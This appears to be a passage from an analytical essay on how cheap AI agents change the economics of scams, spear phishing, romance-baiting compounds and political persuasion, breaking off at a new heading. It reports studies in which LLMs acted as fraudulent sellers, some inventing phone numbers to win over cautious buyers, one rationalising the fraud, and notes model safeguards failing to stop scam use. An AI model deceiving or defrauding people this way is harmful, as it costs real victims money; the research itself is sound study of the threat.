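Victim density, *d*, also depends on who does the persuading. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted that LLMs would take over persuading people who reply. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing*, they also expected a subtler and more flexible scammer to catch a wider range of people. In the model's terms, *d* would rise and C would fall.

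Raising *d*, the share of people who are viable, from 1% to 2% would increase the number of victims in the table from 338 to about 980, with the cost still at $10. That is almost as large an increase as cutting the cost to a thousandth. An agent could also be considerably worse than a human scammer and still do more damage. If it could win over only half of the viable people, an attacker paying one cent per person would still find about 500 victims, roughly 50% more than the human scammer. The agent would have to be about a third as effective as the human to find no more victims than the human does. These figures assume that the score works equally well in every case, and they don't measure how persuasive agents really are.

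Herley assumes that a false positive wastes only the attacker's effort and that the risk of arrest is negligible. But people who don't fall for a scam can report it, and an attacker who pursues almost sixty times as many people gives almost sixty times as many the chance to do so. Platforms can close an account after a few complaints. If each wasted conversation shortens the life of an account, that conversation may cost the attacker several cents when the tokens cost half a cent, and screening targets is worth something again.

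### Fewer absurd letters and more patient scammers

The model predicts that attackers who use cheap agents will write more believable openings. An absurd story drives away some people who would pay, and driving away those who are unlikely to pay saves little when conversation is cheap. People who follow the advice to look for far-fetched stories would then miss more scams.

Where screening is still worthwhile, attackers will probably do it during the conversation instead of through the opening message. The writer of a 419 letter had to choose the wording before knowing anything about the readers. An agent can talk to everyone for a few turns, learn from the answers, and use scarce accounts or human colleagues only on the best prospects. Workers in scam compounds already sort targets this way by hand.

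Scammers who use AI agents will probably also take longer to give up. At half a cent for ten turns, one more reply costs about a twentieth of a cent, so if the scam would bring in $70, the reply is worth sending even if it raises the chance of success by only one in 140,000. A human scammer would drop a sceptical target much sooner. An agent's patience can also mislead people, who sometimes take patience as a sign of sincerity because a busy stranger has to give something up to keep talking.

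However, more believable letters would be weak evidence for Herley's theory. LLMs write fluent, plausible text by default, so scam letters would improve even if scammers had mentioned Nigeria only out of habit. A better test would be how long scammers keep talking to people who seem unlikely to pay. If Herley is right about what limited scammers, those who use agents should keep talking to people whom human scammers would abandon, except where accounts are expensive or likely to be reported.

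## Small thefts and personalised phishing against ordinary people

Cheap AI conversation should make the most difference to scams in which the typical victim wasn't worth the labour. Some of these scams take only a few dollars at a time but still need someone to chat with each victim. Others begin with a message researched for one person who isn't wealthy. Researchers have tried AI systems on both kinds, but none of their studies measured how much money real victims would lose.

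### A delivery fee for free furniture

Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, chose a common scam on buy-and-sell sites such as Facebook Marketplace. A seller offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and the furniture never arrives. If the buyer hesitates, the seller offers to take $35 now and $35 on delivery. Ten LLMs each played this seller in 120 conversations, 30 with each of four simulated buyers.

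All four buyers wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery, but they needed different kinds of reassurance. The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted delivery within a day or two, on terms that didn't keep changing. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept a split payment or a firm delivery time. The guarded buyer didn't send money to strangers, and wanted a phone number, a full name or some other sign that the recipient could be traced.

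The buyer paid at least part of the fee in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The costs in the table cover both sides of the conversation.

| Model | Payments in 120 conversations | Payments by the guarded buyer (of 30) | Payments after the seller recognised the scam | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | 9 | 0.1¢ |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | 1 | 0.4¢ |
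| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | 29 | 3.8¢ |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.3¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | unknown | 5.4¢ |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89 | 1 | 0 | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 65 | 2.6¢ |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 0 | 4 | 3.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 13.3¢ |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no payments |

A scammer can pick whichever model works best, so the average cost across all ten models, about 2.5 cents per payment, matters little. DeepSeek's model collected the most payments and was the cheapest. Grok refused every time, and Muse broke off 55 conversations to warn the buyer. Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which would leave a scammer with nothing.

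When the model agreed to sell, three of the buyers paid in about 90% of conversations, and the guarded buyer paid in 21%. Some models got past the guarded buyer by making up a person. Kimi gave this buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and DeepSeek did so in eight, and the buyer paid every time. The simulated buyers could only chat, so they couldn't call the number as a real buyer could.

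In 472 conversations, the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these, and the seller took it in the other 133. The true number may be higher, because Squire couldn't read GPT's reasoning. Sonnet was the seller in nearly half of the 133. In one, it concluded in its reasoning that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", though it had no furniture and no means of delivering any. Among sellers that went on selling, those that had recognised the scam were paid 48% of the time, compared with 85% for those whose readable reasoning showed no sign of recognising it.

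These percentages do not show how often real people would pay. Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and specified what would persuade each of them. The same model also played both seller and buyer, so a high score could mean a skilful seller or an easy buyer. The buyers also made some mistakes that no human would make. In 35 conversations, Muse's buyers treated warnings as possible "prompt injections" (text planted to hijack an AI system), and some of them ignored good advice as a result.

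The finding about cost is more robust. If real people paid only a hundredth as often as the simulated buyers, the conversations needed to get one payment would cost about $2.50 on average, or ten cents with DeepSeek. Both are small compared with a theft of $35 or $70.

However, the study left out accounts, listings and cash-out, which could easily cost more than the conversations. At a hundredth of its simulated success rate, DeepSeek would need about 115 conversations for each payment. If an account costs $1 and lasts for ten conversations, the scammer would spend about $12 on accounts and ten cents on conversations per payment. That still leaves a profit, but the scam might also be profitable with human labour. At five minutes each, 115 conversations would cost about $70 at the US federal minimum wage, which is the entire fee, but only about $19 at $2 an hour. On these assumptions, an agent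 would make the scam profitable for people in rich countries, and more profitable for people in poor countries who could already profit from it.

### Researching one person for a few cents

Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* on 101 volunteers, recruited mainly at universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails but were not told the emails would be phishing. The team divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25.

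One group received an ordinary spam email, slightly adapted to get through the filters, and 12% clicked on the link. Human experts wrote the email for another group, and 54% clicked. For the remaining two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. The click rate was 54% when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person could correct its work. Of the profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, and 4% described the wrong person.

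The researchers also did the tool's job by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes each. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage they used for an attacker in a poorer country, that labour would cost $3.10 per person, compared with about four cents for the tool.

The trial doesn't clearly show that AI had caught up with human experts at spear phishing, though it is often taken to. In groups of 25, one more click raises the rate by four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, and it did as well as the individually researched ones. Most of the improvement over spam may therefore have come from offering students something they wanted. Heiding and colleagues argued that one email wouldn't work as well on a larger and more varied population, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The volunteers had also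 stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online.

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates for the same number of people, so it doesn't count as a second trial.

In a much larger study, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested about 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses, which were used as search queries. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) identifies these people as employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. According to the security vendor Phishing Tackle, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. This is the best evidence so far that researching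 each target makes people more likely to click. The gain is smaller than the 4.5-fold gain in the older experiment that Herley cited, but the research no longer takes a person's time.

Messages written without researching the recipient do worse, though the trials are hard to compare. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, 11% of the volunteers but only about one for every 22 emails. The emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. No group received emails written by humans, so the trial didn't measure whether AI made the emails more or less effective.

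Personal details are also available on social media. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh used five older models, including GPT-4, to write nearly 18,000 emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough. The paper puts the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email. But the average token counts it reports for GPT-4 would cost about 1.2 cents at the prices it quotes for GPT-4o, which is still less than the other teams paid.

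Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had three LLMs judge these emails instead of sending them to anyone. The LLMs answered yes or no on eight qualities, such as whether the email was persuasive and whether the sender seemed credible, and two people checked the verdicts on 150 emails. The LLMs rated more than 99% of GPT-4's emails persuasive, compared with 33% of a sample of real phishing emails.

In a separate survey, 70 people rated emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. People who saw the AI-written phishing found it slightly less suspicious than genuine business emails, which they rated 3.11. But they were judging messages addressed to somebody else, and couldn't tell whether the personal details were true. The emails mentioned between 17 and 50 names, places and other specifics, but usually only one or two came from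 the target's posts, and the models had invented most of the rest.

Invented details can give an email away. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had GPT-4o write phishing emails from the answers, and asked the same workers to rate them. The emails had four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each step up raised the odds that someone would say they'd open the link by 28%, so the odds were about twice as high at the top level as at the bottom. But details that were wrong or vague, or that didn't belong in an email, made people suspicious. (The workers knew that every message was simulated phishing, so their answers don't predict what they would do with a real inbox.)

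An attacker who relies on web searches can't easily tell which details are wrong. At a few cents per message, accepting some failures may be cheaper than checking the details, unless the people who notice the errors report the sender.

### From a click to a loss

Clicking on a link alone doesn't cost anyone money. The thief still has to get the person to enter a password or make a payment, and often has to get into an account and move the money out. The trials stopped at the click, then showed people an explanation or a survey. One person who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

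To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful theft brings in $136. For the share of clicks that lead to a theft, they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, using 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% as low, middle and high values. At the middle rate, an attacker using fully automated emails would make about $95 an hour more than in an ordinary job at Russian wages, while one writing expert emails by hand would make $2 an hour less.

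Building the tool took 260 hours, which the team valued at $16,120. To earn that back, an attacker would have to email about 2,900 people at the high conversion rate, 10,200 at the middle rate and 54,100 at the low rate.

The real range may be wider. One in 12 visits to Storm's greeting-card sites led someone to run the download, which is slightly above the high value. But only one in 376 visits to the pharmacy site led to an attempted purchase, and at that rate, by the same calculation, the attacker would have to email about 300,000 people. Nobody knows which of these a theft resembles more closely, but it probably depends on whether the victim has to pay or only type in a password.

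The value of a click also determines whether personalising an email is worthwhile. Under the team's middle assumptions, a click is worth about $3.20, so spending three cents per message pays if it produces one extra click per hundred emails. Storm's pharmacy emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent each, so three cents is far too much to spend on every address on a spammer's list. Cheap personalisation suits attackers whose messages reach the inbox and who can take a lot of money from people who respond.

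Heiding and colleagues also left out the time attackers spend turning a click into money, so they noted that their profit estimates were probably too high. AI agents might do some of that work too.

### Voice agents that move the money

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang gave voice agents built on GPT-4o a web browser and had them attempt five phone scams, five times each. A researcher played a victim who readily gave up passwords and security codes. The agents succeeded in 36% of calls overall, with success rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam.

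The hardest scam was a bank transfer. The agent posed as the bank, asked for the login details and the security code, signed in to a real Bank of America account and sent the money. This took 26 actions and about three minutes, and the agent succeeded in one call out of five. In other scams, many of the failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password.

The average cost was under 75 cents per successful scam, ranging from 12 cents for stealing cryptocurrency to $2.51 for the bank transfer. These figures exclude failed calls. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one, the average would be about $1.80 per successful scam. Fang and colleagues showed that an agent could carry out the steps of a theft, but the victim believed everything, so they didn't test whether the agent could persuade anyone.

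Other studies have come closer to testing persuasion. In *ScamAgents* (2025), which simulated 300 calls without human victims, the most successful model completed 74% of its scams. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a phone system by Figueiredo and colleagues that obtained sensitive information at "substantial rates" in controlled experiments. DEF CON, a large hacker conference, now regularly holds an AI version of its phone deception contest, according to Squire. None of these tests measures how much a voice agent would take from people who hadn't agreed to take part.

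### A fake job interview for Rust programmers

Criminals have also aimed elaborate cons at people who are neither rich nor famous. *Anatomy of a Failed (Nation-State?) Attack* (2026) describes one from June 2026, aimed at a developer in Canada who publishes code in the programming language Rust. It began with an email from a supposed investor at a Singapore venture capital firm, which the developer later found was defunct. The investor said he wanted an adviser for two young companies. He had a LinkedIn profile, both companies had some presence online, and after a few emails he and the developer spoke on a call.

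The investor then sent a folder of code as a test. Running it as instructed would have installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the developer's computer. The developer found the task odd and so asked Claude to scan the folder first, and Claude found the hidden program.

Other Rust programmers had similar experiences, apparently in the same campaign. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, who is on Rust's security response team, mentions at least five reports from prominent members of the community. He doesn't know whether the attackers succeeded with anyone.

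It is unclear how much the attackers used AI. The developer noticed signs of LLM writing in the messages, but many honest businesspeople also use LLMs for their email. The man on the call had a German accent and kept his camera off. His voice could have been synthetic, but nothing in the account suggests it was. Either an LLM or a programmer could have built the websites and written the code.

The attackers' identity is also unknown. Elastic Security Labs caught a group aligned with North Korea using a fake job posting and a coding challenge in much the same way, but a similar method doesn't prove that the same people were responsible. Landing.Jobs retells another case from The Register, in which a developer met convincing interviewers on camera, then ran their test and lost 634 saved passwords in under a minute.

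Just before he learned of the attacks, Goregaokar had published a post about a hypothetical scam that uses fake job interviews. He points out that no part of it requires an LLM. A scammer could always have built a website, held interviews and read through a victim's email, but this used to be expensive.

The targeting of Rust programmers is also weaker evidence for cheap attacks on ordinary people than it seems. Their own savings may be modest, but other people's software relies on the code they publish, so an attacker who controls one of their computers might reach thousands of businesses. Patrick McKenzie, who hosts the podcast, suspected that this was the aim. Access to that many businesses could justify weeks of skilled human work.

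McKenzie expects that within six to 12 months, anyone who can buy a $500 gift card will be worth targeting this way. If a con takes $500 and works once in 200 attempts, the attacker can spend up to $2.50 on each target without losing money. A low-paid caller is still cheaper than GPT-Live, so most of the saving would come from automating the work before the call. When Heiding and colleagues researched a person and wrote the first email by hand, it took long enough that the labour would cost at least $2.50 even at Russian wages, while their tool did both for four cents.

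## Long confidence scams run with or without human workers

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone online, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Many reports call this "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which pays for a great deal of human labour, so these scams were profitable long before AI agents existed. Agents could still change who conducts the conversations and which targets the scammers give up on.

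### Who does what in a scam compound

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

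In the Hook stage, workers send "wrong number" texts or write to people from fake dating profiles, often set up with identities that cost $70–100 each. In the first few conversations, a worker has to learn the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. Compounds drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts, which is consistent with Herley's model when every conversation takes a worker's time.

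The Line stage lasts weeks or months. Workers message the target every day, following scripts and posing as someone who is usually attractive and self-made. One survivor played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it. If a target insists on a video call, the scammers use face-swapping software or bring in a stand-in.

Once the target trusts the character, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist for the Sinker stage. The specialist introduces the investment platform, shows the target some early gains and often lets them withdraw a little money. The specialist then presses them to invest more, and anyone who tries to get their money out is told about invented fees and "system errors". A survivor from a Cambodian compound had heard that a copy of the platform cost a little over $200.

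In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but the staffing data come from this one division. If other compounds are similar, most of their workers spend their days typing scripted messages, work an LLM might be able to do.

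### A week of messages from a person and an AI

The team tested this on 22 volunteers, who thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

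To avoid being recognised as a chatbot, the agent waited before replying, split its answers into short messages, added typos and restarted the conversation after long silences. At the start of each day, it received a new prompt containing its character's life story, a plan for the day, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the person. If they had trusted both equally, a gap this large would appear in about seven of every 1,000 such trials (p = 0.007). The AI scored higher on all four scales that made up the overall score, though chance could explain the gap on two of them. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the person persuaded four (18%).

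A difference of six people is weak evidence. A result this lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the four people who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The AI and the person also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game respectively, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

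The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. A real scammer with months of practice, who faces a beating for missing a quota, might do better. The volunteers came from the same university and its networks and had agreed to keep talking every day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's message. Installing a free app also takes far less trust than handing over savings.

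Some volunteers wondered whether the AI was human. One asked outright and believed the agent's story about typing between work projects. But when the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. The question may also have been easy because the volunteers could compare two partners and knew that exactly one was an AI. A real target has only one partner to judge and isn't warned that it might be an AI.

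The trial is good evidence that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week with someone who doesn't expect an AI, but weak evidence that it does so better than a professional. The safeguards tested, in the models and in separate content filters, did not stop this kind of use.

### How compounds use AI now

All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onward used ChatGPT in their daily work, usually by copying and pasting. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone or draft a reply from the chat history. A few compounds were testing systems that let one worker answer several targets at once. The team heard of automated Hook stages, but not of an agent that ran the whole Line stage or a complete scam. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models.

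Commercial software has since made the workers more productive. *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the research group C4ADS (Di Girolamo, 2026), examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One puts conversations from 15 platforms on a single screen, suggests or sends replies, and was designed to show whether a colleague has already spoken to the target. Another translates between more than 100 languages and has a chatbot that helps a worker pose as someone else, such as an engineer. A third takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and writes reports on their behaviour for managers. The report relies partly on the developers' advertising and code, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often anyone uses each feature.

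*Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. With AI-based software, he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors carried electric batons between the desks. His records show about 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in one month, so most of them can't have received more than a few messages.

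These AI tools also make it harder for an AI agent to compete with human workers, because they make human-run scams cheaper too. If translation software lets workers talk to targets whose language they don't speak, a compound can recruit from almost anywhere. If suggested replies let a worker handle twice as many targets, each conversation costs half as much in labour.

The companies that sell the models report a similar mix of people and software. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, translate and talk to victims. In WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Michael Flossman, who leads a threat intelligence team at OpenAI, said its investigators had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case.

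OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the case closest to full automation. A network very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to Telegram. Human workers and automated messages continued the conversation there until a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

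OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT for long romantic conversations but was evidently still recruiting people to talk. The network also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas.

However, OpenAI can only report on scammers who use its own models and get caught. It probably wouldn't detect a gang that ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The lack of any documented case is good evidence that fully automated romance scams weren't common by mid-2026, but someone may still have built one.

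### The price of a thirty-day relationship

A rough calculation can test the insiders' claim about cost. Suppose an agent keeps up a relationship for 30 days and sends 40 messages a day, each in reply to one from the target, and that each message is 20 words, or about 30 tokens. The message count and length are midpoints of the ranges in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which used 30 to 50 turns a day in its simulated scam dialogues, with an agent that wrote 10 to 30 words at a time.

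The agent rereads its prompt before every reply. Using the same design as in the trial, suppose that:

- the character, instructions and daily plan take up 2,000 tokens
- the last 20 messages from the day before take up 600
- each earlier day adds a 200-token summary
- the day's own messages accumulate as the conversation goes on
- the model writes 200 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply.

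On the first day, the model reads about 150,000 tokens. By the thirtieth, the summaries have raised this to about 380,000. Over the month, including writing the summaries, it reads 8.1 million tokens and writes 280,000. At the late 2026 prices given earlier, that costs $2.77 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at peak hours and about $76 with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Discounts for recently processed text would lower these costs when the target replies quickly.

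The cost of a worker is harder to estimate. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports wages of $300–700 a month for workers who are paid at all. Compounds also buy workers from each other, for $1,000–15,000 in Cambodia. One trafficking victim alleged that the manager of a Cambodian operation paid the local police $30,000 a month, which would be $100 per worker if the operation had 300 workers.

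A low estimate of what a worker costs is $300 a month, for someone who gets the lowest wage or only food and a bed. A higher estimate of $1,500 could consist of a $500 wage, a $5,000 purchase price for the worker spread over a year, $100 in bribes and about $480 for food, rent, guards and supervision. If each worker keeps up 40 relationships and sends 40 messages a day in each, they send a message about every half-minute for 14 hours, which is probably near the limit even with copying and pasting.

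| Who does the talking | Cost of one thirty-day relationship |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $2.77 |
| Worker costing $300 a month | $7.50 |
| Worker costing $1,500 a month | $37.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $76 |

On these assumptions, forced labour still costs less than the leading models but now costs more than a good cheap one. The trial's agent also called a model for smaller decisions, such as whether to react with an emoji. Even if those calls doubled the cost, DeepSeek's model would cost less than the cheapest worker. A worker who talks to 100 people costs as little as $3 per person, but has time to send each of them only about 16 messages a day. An agent sending that few messages would cost about $1 per person.

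The insiders may well have been right in 2025. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same relationship would have cost about $29, nearly four times as much as the cheapest worker. But cheaper models were already available then, so the price of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The interviewees' bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. A gang can now avoid that risk by running DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines. Workers who paste text into an ordinary ChatGPT account also don't pay by the token, so the compound was already getting much of the benefit of an LLM at little extra cost.

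Gangs can also make money from the workers themselves. Amerhauser and Thill report that families have paid ransoms of $3,000–100,000, and that some compounds in Myanmar charge workers $1,500–22,000 to leave. One person who earned $600 a month reportedly spent all of it repaying debts to the employer. For a gang that already has a compound and workers it can ransom or resell, the net cost of using them to chat with victims may be close to zero. A new operation would have to pay for the building, guards and workers, so I expect full automation to appear first among newcomers.

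The cheapest option isn't always the most profitable. Amerhauser and Thill put the average transfer in a romance scam at nearly $4,600 in 2023, and victims often make several. A leading model costs about $39 more per relationship than the $1,500 worker, so it would cover the difference by winning one extra transfer in about 120 relationships. That would be easy if the trial's result held up against real scammers, but nobody has tested whether it does.

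### If agents take over the talking

If relationships cost less to maintain, scammers would have a reason to keep targets they now drop. Someone who has a one in 60 chance of losing $300 is worth an average of $5 to a scammer. That doesn't cover even the cheapest worker in the table, but it does cover DeepSeek's model. Waiting for people who rarely reply would cost almost nothing, because the model uses no tokens while a target is silent.

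The specialists who run the Sinker stage would then become the bottleneck. If agents delivered ten times as many trusting targets, the same specialists would have time for only a tenth of them, and would presumably choose the richest. Poorer people would be at greater risk only if agents also ran the Sinker stage. Insiders considered that stage too important to automate because a mistake could waste weeks of work, but weeks of an agent's work cost only a few dollars. A gang might therefore use an agent to take $300 from one victim and a person to take $100,000 from another.

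Raids would matter less, since agents can run on rented servers in another country and the remaining specialists and programmers could work from ordinary flats. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Ling Li, one of the researchers on *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, warns that governments may lose interest once traffickers threaten fewer of their citizens, and that police will find it harder to recruit informants. Pressure for crackdowns has often followed a crime against a foreigner, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025.

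So far, the gangs don't seem to be abandoning their compounds. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. Local landlords and militias also have a reason to keep protecting scams that use human workers, because they would lose income if the workers left. Amerhauser and Thill report that an armed group in the Myanmar town of Shwe Kokko charged a tax of about $248 on every worker in 2024.

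Demand for trafficked workers may still fall. At the prices above, an agent could do one worker's share of the chatting for about $110 a month, well below the lowest reported wage. But gangs won't necessarily free workers they no longer need, because they could sell them or demand a ransom instead. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, told Ang that criminal networks would use their trafficking routes for other purposes, and that AI would "simply reshape what we are seeing".

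## Political and commercial persuasion when each conversation is cheap

A scammer earns money from each victim, but a political campaign wants votes or changed opinions, which have no obvious price. The useful figure for a campaign is the cost per person persuaded. Let *a* be the cost of getting someone into a conversation, *c* the cost of the conversation, and *q* the added chance that the person changes their mind and stays persuaded for as long as the campaign needs. Then

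cost per person persuaded = (*a* + *c*) / *q*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign spends $4 on advertising for each person who starts a conversation, and that one conversation in 20 changes a vote. If a worker is paid $1 to hold each conversation, each changed vote costs $100. If a persuasive agent does it for one cent, each changed vote costs about $80. Cutting the cost of the conversation by 99% therefore cuts the cost of a changed vote by only about 20%. For an organisation whose audience comes to it for free, the cost would fall from $20 per changed vote to 20 cents.

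### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues (707 in all) with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

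Giving the models details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Personal details made far more difference in the large phishing trial at TU Braunschweig, possibly because a phishing email has to get a stranger's attention, while the participants here were already paying attention.

Telling models to supply facts and evidence helped more, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need an expensive model to be persuasive.

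The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. An LLM judged 81% of all claims accurate, and the team checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it wasn't. Telling a model to make up facts produced more false claims but no more persuasion, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to supply dozens of facts runs short of true ones.

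*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than those typical of political advertising. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the US experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These are points on a scale of candidate preference, not the percentage of people who switched their vote.

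Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which a covert campaign would not disclose.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems out-persuaded elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Speed seems to explain the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who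 had practised against it.

Conversations can also get people to act. In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with seven pence for talking to a canvasser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but gained the fewest signatures.

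Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 UK trial, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third left after more than a month. In the study that compared AI with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. A campaign that talks to people shortly before an election could keep much of the effect until polling day, but changing opinions for years would cost far more per person.

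### What a persuaded voter costs

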